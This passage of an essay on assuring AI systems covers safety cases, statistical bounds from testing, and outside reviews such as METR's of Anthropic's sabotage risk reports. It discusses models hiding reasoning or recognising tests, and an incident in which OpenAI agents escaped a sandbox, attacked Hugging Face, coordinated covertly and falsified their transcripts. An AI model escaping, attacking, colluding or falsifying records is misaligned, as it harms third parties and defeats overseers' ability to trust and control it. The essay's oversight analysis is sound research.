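| Superforecasters: $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
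| AI researchers (median): AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |

A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at the stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The last prediction comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. They were wrong by about 28 years on a question central to their field.

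Some forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far.

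The long list of misses makes the evidence against experts look stronger than it is. Many of the misses had the same cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and people who guessed that it wouldn't were then wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. Todd also chose which predictions to review, and some of those he scored were his own. The outcome fell outside his range in two of his five formal forecasts. If those were 90% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 8% of the time, so five forecasts can't show much about one person.

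The ranking of the groups is more informative. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting world politics, but their skill didn't carry over to AI. This is much what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's account of fractionated expertise, and it is a reason to be wary of weighting a panel on AI risk by its members' answers to general questions. Averaging the panel's forecasts would not have helped much, because most members were wrong in the same direction.

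Todd's forecasts became more accurate with feedback. He says he had given too little weight to the faster trend and misread how test scores rise. A move from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. That took less than a year because new benchmark scores come out every few weeks. An assurer who predicts whether a safeguard will hold may wait much longer to find out.

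Assurers should therefore be cautious about any opinion that depends on what AI will be unable to do next year. This problem can affect the hospital's system even though its model doesn't improve between updates, because the family doctors who write to the hospital can start using AI whenever they like. A doctor who used to send three lines may soon send a full page in the same fluent style as everyone else, and anything the system had learned from the length and tone of letters would no longer be useful. An assurer who tested the system on letters that doctors wrote themselves should say so in the opinion, and should state the share of AI-written letters at which the hospital ought to ask for a new test.

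## How assurers argue from evidence to a safety claim

An assurer who puts that condition in the opinion states one step of an argument, that the test results apply to the hospital only while its letters resemble those in the test. A safety case sets out every such step in writing so that other people can look for one that fails. People can write a safety case without thinking very hard, as happened with the Nimrod, but even then the written argument gives critics specific claims to challenge.

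*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a safety case as claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of the observations, measurements and experiments that directly justify some of those claims. The argument connects claims and evidence in steps. Each step establishes a larger claim from smaller ones or from evidence, up to the top claim that the reader cares about. Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case", which covers properties such as security as well as safety.

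*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that an auditor can inspect every document a technical standard requires, but the reason these documents show the product is safe stays implicit. This becomes a problem when an assumption behind the standard stops being true. Standards for industrial machinery assume fairly simple safety functions, such as a light barrier that stops a machine when somebody walks through it. A mobile robot that has to steer around a cyclist needs a more complex one. Under these standards, the most demanding safety functions should also fail no more than once in 10,000 uses. Adler and Klaes put the usual error rate of machine learning models on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand.

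### A small safety case for the hospital

The top claim might be that, for the next twelve months in the hospital's adult clinics, the system will file as routine fewer than one in a hundred of the letters that a panel of consultants would mark urgent. The claim excludes children because the assurer has too few of their letters. Four smaller claims support it:

| Topic | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
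| Scanning | Every page of each letter reaches the model in readable form | Page counts for 500 scanned letters |
| Testing | The model misfiles fewer than one in a hundred urgent letters of the kind tested | 300 urgent letters from last year's post, none misfiled |
| Letters | This year's letters resemble the ones in the test | A monthly comparison of their length, style and source |
| Settings | The clinic uses the version and threshold that the assurer tested | A log that alerts the hospital to any change |

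The argument is that a model that misfiled few urgent letters in the test will misfile few in the clinic if it gets complete letters of the same kind and runs with the same settings. The safety claim depends on the test result and all three conditions, since even a perfect test result is weak evidence of how the model will file a letter whose second page it never received.

An assurer should then ask what could make the top claim false even if all four smaller claims were true. For example, the hospital might appoint new consultants with a stricter idea of "urgent". Barrett and colleagues suggest adding a "completeness claim" wherever a step depends on having identified all the relevant cases. This is often the weakest claim in the argument, because its only support is that several knowledgeable people tried to think of other cases and couldn't.

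The developer can't establish the scanning claim, because the scanner belongs to the hospital. Adler and Klaes describe a modular approach to this problem, in which each supplier writes a case that states its assumptions, and whoever uses the component has to show that those assumptions hold. In their example, a camera that detects workers by their body heat works only if heat is detectable through their clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what people wear. The referral system's developer would likewise write "provided that every page arrives", and the hospital would have to ensure this.

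### What the tests alone support

The calculation behind the audit risk model's 207 letters also applies to a sample of 300. A model that misfiles one urgent letter in a hundred has about a 4.9% chance of making no errors in 300 independent urgent letters, and a model with a higher error rate has an even smaller chance. So 300 letters without an error give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. As a rule of thumb, the bound is three divided by the number of error-free letters, so the hospital would need about 3,000 of them to support a limit of one in a thousand.

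The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test can't show that. If the hospital receives 6,000 urgent letters a year, a test of 300 with no failures is compatible with about 60 patients a year waiting too long.

The same 300 letters give about 78% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, 95% that it is below 1%, and 99.8% that it is below 2%. Barrett and colleagues describe this trade-off for safety cases in general, where a developer can make a weaker claim and have more confidence in it. Readers therefore need to know which claim a figure such as "99.8% confident" refers to.

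The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Suppose the 300 letters came from 30 doctors, and that the model either handles a doctor's style or doesn't. The assurer then has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%. If the sample had included children, only about six of the 300 letters would have been about them. Even if the model had made no errors on those six, the upper bound for letters about children would be 39%.

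Deciding whether the trials resemble real use takes judgement, because more testing of the same kind can't settle it. The hospital could test the system on another thousand letters from last year and still not know how it handles letters that doctors write with AI this year. Somebody who knows how family doctors work has to decide which differences between the trials and real use matter.

For very dangerous systems, even perfectly representative tests would take too long. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a critical failure in a commercial aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies of the system. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n is only about even. By the same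 reasoning, after the hospital's clean test, there is a roughly even chance that the next 300 urgent letters, which the hospital receives in less than three weeks, will also be free of errors.

Aircraft makers know more about a system than its test results. They design it so that engineers can understand it almost completely, and they document why it should have no critical faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if this work justifies 95% confidence that there are none, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. A new aircraft type also starts with only a few planes, so the maker at first needs confidence for perhaps 100,000 hours of flight, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can provide. The first year's flights then provide evidence for the second year.

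Bloomfield and Rushby think near-complete understanding is infeasible for machine learning, so an AI system may not qualify for the tenfold multiplier. The hospital could still copy the gradual start by using the system in one clinic for two months while a clinician rereads everything in the routine pile, and expanding only if that goes well.

Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer to rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards". At a hospital where a model scores scanned letters, for example, a short ordinary program could send any letter containing "suspected cancer" to a clinician, whatever the model's score. An assurer can check this program line by line. But it would miss a letter that describes the symptoms without using the phrase, and it reads the same scanned text as the model, so neither would see a page missing from the scan. More generally, Bloomfield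 and Rushby acknowledge that many guards themselves need AI to perceive their surroundings.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. If a clerk notices that the scanner drops second pages, that is a defeater for the scanning claim. If the developer trained the model on some of the test letters, the claim about testing might still be true, but the evidence for it is much weaker. If doctors start writing with AI, the test result is still correct, but the step from the test to this year's clinic fails.

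Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a method called Assurance 2.0, which is centred on defeaters. As Diemert and colleagues summarise it, assurers look at the argument from three perspectives. From the positive perspective, the writers build a sound argument and may estimate how strongly the evidence supports it. From the negative perspective, they and others search for defeaters and try to resolve each one by changing the system, adding evidence or correcting the argument. The residual perspective covers the remaining doubts, which somebody has to accept openly. The hospital might accept that an occasional letter will be so vague that even the consultants disagree about it, but it shouldn't accept the dropped pages, because it can fix that problem.

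Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own safety cases because they usually want to reach a particular conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend accepting this bias and asking other people to argue against the case. The team that writes the case criticises it first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it, then outsiders such as testing organisations or government agencies. The writers revise the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because a prosecutor will argue the other side. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved said the reviewers found the risk partly because they weren't inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

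The comparison with a trial is useful, but it overstates how much an outside reviewer of an AI system can find out. A prosecutor can call witnesses and demand documents, while the reviewer often sees only what the developer chooses to share. The two sides' biases are unlikely to cancel out if one side has most of the evidence.

It is unclear how much more confident people should be in a case once its writers have resolved a defeater. Diemert and colleagues describe two views. One is that resolving a doubt only restores the confidence people had before it came up. The other is that the case now deserves more confidence than that, because it has survived a challenge. Barrett and colleagues don't take a side. Some researchers count resolved defeaters, so "7 out of 9" means that seven of the nine known doubts have been resolved. This has the same weakness as counting ticks on a checklist, since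 a developer can improve the count by listing trivial doubts and resolving them.

Finding a fault can also be a good reason to have less confidence in everything else. If the hospital discovers the dropped pages by accident, after the developer and the assurer have both approved the scanning, it should wonder what else they missed.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the assurer is 95% confident in each of the four claims in the hospital's case. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%. If they aren't, the assurer can add the four 5% doubts to get 20%, so confidence that all four are true is at least 80%, however the claims are related. It could be as high as 95% if a single cause, such as a careless IT department, would make all four false together.

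Confidence falls further in a longer argument. If a safety claim depends on 20 claims, each held with 95% confidence, the confidence that all 20 are true is about 36% if they are independent. Without that assumption, the 5% doubts could add up to 100%, so no minimum level of confidence is guaranteed.

These figures measure confidence that the argument holds. The top claim might be true even if the argument fails, because the system could stay within its limit despite losing a few pages. The argument also doesn't have to be a single chain. If either of two independent lines of evidence would be enough alone, and the assurer has 80% confidence in each, the chance that at least one holds is 96%. If the two lines share weaknesses, so that their failures have a correlation of 0.3, that chance drops to about 91%.

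Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a frontier AI safety case about cyberattacks. Their top claim was that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. They used an "inability" argument, in which the developer argues that the system can't cause the harm. Developers can also argue that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system can be trusted not to try. An inability argument is the simplest of the three to make, but it can become invalid whenever the models improve.

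They took a fragment of the case with seven components and asked how confident a developer would have to be in each one to reach 95% overall. Both ways of combining doubts gave 99.3% per component. They think developers would find this very hard, especially for claims about future events, and a full safety case would have many more components. They leave open whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed for claims about catastrophic harms, although alternative lines of argument might lower the requirement.

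Barrett and colleagues used a simulated panel of experts to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters, or doubts about the safety case, was to be borne out. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have incentives not to shut a system down and 69% for the concern that serious attacks may go undisclosed. Barrett and colleagues expected more work on the safety case to reduce or remove most of these doubts. Still, a claim is far from 99.3% certain when a serious doubt about it is probably justified.

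Estimates from ten repeated runs varied by only four to seven percentage points. This consistency helps a second assurer who wants to reproduce the calculation, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate.

### What practitioners do about confidence

The practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed were suspicious of numerical confidence estimates, partly because the estimates are subjective. They also complained that the methods for calculating confidence create extra work, come with too little guidance, and may not be trustworthy.

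One method that Diemert and colleagues describe uses a Bayesian network, a diagram for calculating probabilities from the bottom of an argument to the top. For the hospital's small case, the assurer would have to supply nine numbers: a degree of belief in each of the four claims, a strength for each claim's link to the top claim, and a "leakage" value. The assurer would also have to choose how to combine the claims. Nearly all of the numbers would be guesses, and the mathematics, though rigorous, would not make them more accurate.

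Graydon and Holloway had a lot of trouble reproducing the published examples of such methods, and concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone should recommend them for deciding whether to put a critical system into use. The practitioners preferred review by colleagues, but that may not work any better, since it also depends on judgement and leaves less for an outsider to recalculate.

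One reply is that numbers can still help with comparisons even if nobody should believe the total. Suppose the assurer's confidence in the claims about scanning, testing, letters and settings is 99%, 95%, 80% and 97%, which gives 73% overall. Raising confidence in the letters claim to 90% would bring the total to 82%, while raising confidence in the testing claim to 99% would bring it only to 76%. The hospital should therefore spend its money on monitoring the letters before it tests more of them. The advice would be the same even if every figure were a few points too high. Barrett and colleagues propose using numbers in roughly this way, to compare arguments and decide which defeaters to tackle first, while also considering how much work each defeater takes to resolve.

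The reply is correct but incomplete, because a comparison can also be wrong. If the assurer has badly misjudged one claim, perhaps because nobody has looked at the scanner, money spent according to the ranking will go to the wrong place. We also have no reason to think that a method that produces implausible totals will always rank things correctly.

### Safety cases at frontier developers

Frontier AI companies had general policies for managing risk, known as safety frameworks, before they began to write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes these frameworks, which apply to a whole organisation, from safety cases, which assess a particular system. A developer could use a safety case to explain how it followed its framework, including the parts that call for subjective judgement.

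OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and from there to public release.

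Bloomfield and Rushby would recognise the difficulty, since confidence in aviation systems comes from a level of understanding that nobody has of these models. The new rule is still useful because it requires staff to make the argument before the decision. But if only OpenAI's employees review the argument, it isn't assurance in the IAASB's sense.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

The best public record of outside experts judging safety arguments comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models at the time posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine routes to catastrophe, including interference with safety research and with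 decisions in major governments. It also made the general claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a draft review by one of its teams, sample data from its tests, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. It asked to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had done only one interview when it wrote the review. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

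One answer on the list shows how much a follow-up question can matter. Training can put pressure on a model to make its written reasoning look acceptable, which makes that reasoning less useful as evidence. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an assurer working through a checklist would have accepted it without asking for details.

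METR separately rated whether the information behind each major claim was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed with the claim. The separate ratings let a reader see that METR accepted a conclusion but not all of the reasoning behind it. METR also graded individual problems as minor, significant or critical. It reserved "critical" for problems likely to change the report's main conclusion, and found none.

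Most of the disputes were about steps in the argument, not the data. Anthropic had treated the model's vulnerability to manipulation by hostile text as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR agreed that the model was vulnerable but thought this was barely evidence of unreliability. METR also thought the claim about hidden reasoning was too vague about which tasks counted as complex, and doubted that it covered simple ones. This mattered because Anthropic also used that claim to argue, among other things, that its tests of the model's behaviour were trustworthy. METR thought the model might recognise that it was being tested, which could distort the results more than Anthropic allowed for.

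METR also wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. That is a good request to make of any safety case. In the hospital's case, one misfiled urgent letter in the test of 300 would change the conclusion, because the 95% upper bound would rise to about 1.6%.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After Anthropic revised the report, METR's final review listed nine minor and three significant issues. The public got a better report, but a reader who sees only the final ratings can't tell how weak the first draft was.

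### Later reviews

By its next sabotage review, METR was publishing its assessment of the report as it first arrived, along with a second assessment of the revised version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is the first of the pair and covers Claude Opus 4.6. Its ratings can be set beside those from 2025:

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Opus 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that METR rated | 16 | 15 |
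| Agree | 14 | 9 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 5 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Reasoning less than "sufficient" | 3 | 8 |
| Information less than "sufficient" | 3 | 0 |

The ratings for reasoning are worse in 2026, but they aren't quite comparable with the 2025 ratings, which apply to a report that Anthropic had already revised. The 2026 ratings apply to an unrevised report, and after Anthropic revised it, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

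METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. These positions are consistent because Anthropic's claims could partly substitute for one another. If a model has no dangerous goals, it can be safe even if it would be able to hide them. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is reasonable to use in a review in March, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

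The review also shows why an assurer should examine the data behind a summary figure. Anthropic's main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a survey in which none of 16 staff members believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and it could not tell how much. Following up only with people who gave high estimates of a model's abilities tends to bias the survey towards low ones.

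METR listed three issues that it had dropped because of what Anthropic told it in private correspondence, and it described the general content of those exchanges. In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. This seems the right response to a resolved defeater, though it doesn't quite fit either the theory that resolving a defeater restores confidence or the theory that it increases confidence.

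In May, METR (2026) published a review of a different argument, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The staff survey was too small and crude, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

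An assurer who reported only "agree" in a case like this would mislead the reader about the developer. The conclusion was probably correct, but the developer had not shown that it was, and the same reasoning might fail with a more capable model. The hospital would want to know this before relying on the developer's next report.

All these reviews state confidence in words. The summary of the first review calls the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 "low", while the main text calls the risk from using Opus 4 inside Anthropic "very low". Anthropic treats these as separate ratings. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" that month. Unless each phrase has at least a rough probability attached, readers can't tell how large that change was, and nobody can later score the reviewers'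 calibration. A probability range would avoid the false precision of an exact figure and still let METR and Anthropic find out whether they mean the same thing by "very low".

Outcomes give little feedback on risk estimates, because the absence of a catastrophe fits a risk of one in a thousand about as well as a risk of one in twenty. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about how its models would perform, so that surprises would come to light. Such predictions would test the company's understanding much sooner than waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, and reviewers could make them too.

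The reviews have varied in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR that October as relatively lightweight, because they saw only Anthropic's internal report. METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But they call for different actions, and a single overall verdict would have hidden the finding that the threshold may already have been crossed.

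METR explained its wider findings in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Outsiders can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't check whether another expert would have interpreted the evidence differently.

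## What the assurer is allowed to see

METR's reviewers had at least seen the evidence that Anthropic kept out of their published assessment. Many assurers see far less, and good judgement can't make up for missing evidence. If the hospital's assurer reads only the test reports that the developer chooses to send, the assurer may weigh them perfectly and still approve a system that failed a test the developer didn't report.

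Access means what the assurer may see, run, question and publish. The developer usually decides this before the work starts, when the assurer doesn't yet know which documents or tests will matter.

### Kinds of access

With black-box access, the assurer sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs. At the hospital, the assurer would submit a letter and get back the word "routine". Grey-box access adds some of the information behind the answer, such as the urgency score or, for a language model, the probability it gave to each word. With white-box access, the assurer can inspect the model's internals, including its weights and the numbers each layer computes while processing a letter.

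A grey-box assurer could see that a letter about weight loss scored 0.49 when the threshold for "urgent" was 0.50. To a black-box assurer, this letter would look the same as one that scored 0.02. A white-box assurer might be able to see whether the model had responded to the symptoms or to the length of the letter.

Developers resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. The worry is reasonable, since outsiders have extracted training data and trained imitations of a model through black-box access alone, but a developer with a fault to hide would give the same reason.

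The assurer needs more than access to the model, although arguments about access tend to focus on that. Documents can show what the developer knew and when. Staff can explain why somebody dropped a test. Logs record what the system did with real letters, which no test can fully reproduce. The assurer also needs time, enough computing power to run the tests, and the right to publish the results. An assurer with white-box access for two days could easily learn less about the hospital's clinic than one with black-box access and six months of logs. If the contract forbids publication, the hospital will have to accept the conclusion without seeing the reasons.

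### What more access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps an auditor and whether other resources can substitute for it. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how many of the model's layers the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, which was their measure of computing power.

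| Audit task | Models examined | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect an answer that the model really gave to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Deeper access |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Access to one internal layer |

In the fairness task, more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees. The hospital's error rate is the same kind of quantity. Its assurer tested 300 urgent letters without looking inside the model, and testing 3,000 would have improved the estimate more than a copy of the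 weights would have.

The second task tests whether the probe can detect cheating by the developer, such as secretly returning the model's answer to an easier letter than the one the assurer submitted. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the final answer scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe could also see the number behind the answer, by 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. Faking a consistent set of numbers throughout the network is harder for a developer than faking one answer.

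Lie detection was scored the same way, and the layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could partly replace access. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Results varied between the four models, and for one of them, extra data could fully make up for the missing layers.

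Goyal and colleagues trained these probes on lies that the models were instructed to tell. On other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind it was no better than guessing. More training data usually made the probes worse at detecting these other lies. The probes may have partly learned to detect traces of the instruction, which wouldn't help an auditor whose model lies for some other reason.

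A probe is also a poor substitute for a human assurer, because it can't ask an engineer about a strange answer or choose its next query based on the last one. An assurer who suspected a swapped answer could run the same letter through the hospital's own copy of the system, without access to its internals. So the score of 0.5 in the second task shows how little an isolated answer reveals, but a resourceful black-box auditor might still catch the developer. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do better than the probes with the same resources.

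In some ways, the probes were tested under easier conditions than a real auditor would face. They were trained on thousands of correctly labelled examples, but nobody can give the hospital's assurer a thousand referral systems with known manipulations. Many of the published comparisons also use the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the scores. The size of a probe is a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model.

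The exact numbers therefore matter less than the finding that different audit questions need different resources. The hospital's assurer should decide what they want to find out before arguing with the developer over white-box access. If they want to know the error rate, they should probably ask for more letters, but letters may not be enough if they suspect that the model conceals something. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data discovered it, while a team with only black-box access did not.

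### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through a message board they had improvised. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI even to report the incident, according to Goyal and colleagues, so the terms depended on what the company would accept. They appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

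| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| People | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Questions | Seven, agreed on 29 July |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the transcripts from 7 July onwards |
| Data | 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 agent transcripts |
| Staff | Fairly detailed conversations with nine researchers |
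| Main model | No access |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything not already public, apart from the general scope and terms |

The questions covered which models took part, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, which OpenAI added. The agreement excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, the company's safeguards, and its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI has said its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

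About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that even its own researchers could not use it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test how the model behaved in a similar situation.

Shortly before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data with automated tools. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts.

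### How the picture changed between visits

OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which was two days long. METR started with about 80 selected transcripts, asked for more and received about 200 others. METR wrote in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions because it didn't know how complete the data were.

On the second visit, METR tested how much of the relevant activity the transcripts covered by drawing 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could identify the agent behind only three of these. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited METR back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. METR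 already had some of them.

When METR repeated the test on the fuller set, it traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages whose authors are missing. That fits METR's estimate that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that they record a bit over 90% of the activity.

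On the third visit, METR also learned that agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts in at least 96 cases. It would have missed this if it had ended the investigation after the planned two days.

Few assurers show as clearly how they checked whether they had been given everything. The hospital's assurer could do the same by picking a hundred letters from the post room's records and looking for each in the developer's log.

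METR also acknowledges a weakness in its investigation, which having more transcripts made worse. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what they could. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but does not claim it would have caught them if they had. It also says it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

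### What an outsider could believe

The investigators did not measure anything against agreed criteria, so their work was not an assurance engagement as the IAASB defines it. Readers still had to decide how much to rely on it, which depends on the type of finding.

Assurers need the least access to show that something happened. METR read messages in which agents planned the attack together, and those messages would be evidence of planning whatever any missing transcripts contained. Outsiders therefore had good reason to believe that hundreds of agents had cooperated and that many had recognised the attack as outside their task. Findings that something did not happen are much weaker. METR found few attempts to deceive humans, but says its searches could have missed stronger examples, especially rare ones. The investigation gave outsiders no grounds for believing that the behaviour was confined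 to one week in July or that OpenAI had fixed the cause.

Readers also had to trust METR about material they couldn't see. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because METR had seen the removed material and would damage its reputation by misdescribing it, but readers can't check it against the evidence themselves.

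Critics of the terms have a strong case. Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of how unsettled the authority of AI auditors remains, even after a serious incident. OpenAI, whose systems had attacked Hugging Face, helped choose the questions, set the dates and had editorial control over the final text. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own account, published the same day, omitted the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

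The hope of being invited back may also have influenced the investigators. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluators' code of independence has no remedy for this pressure. METR acknowledges that it was conscious a difficult investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

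The best argument for the investigation is that without it, OpenAI could have published its own account alone. A full inquiry into the causes might take weeks or months, and METR's July proposal had recommended starting with narrower investigations to establish basic facts quickly. METR did its work while OpenAI's investigation was under way and staff could still remember what had happened, and it published about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI also gave the investigators unredacted transcripts, and supplied much more data when they showed that the first set was incomplete.

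A quick, narrow inquiry is therefore worth having, but only as a first stage. The agreement would have been much better if it had guaranteed the later visits, because the most important improvement in the evidence depended on OpenAI choosing to invite the researchers back. It should also have committed the company to a second investigation of the excluded questions. An outsider who reads only that "independent researchers investigated" will probably assume that those questions have already been answered.

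### When a model recognises the test

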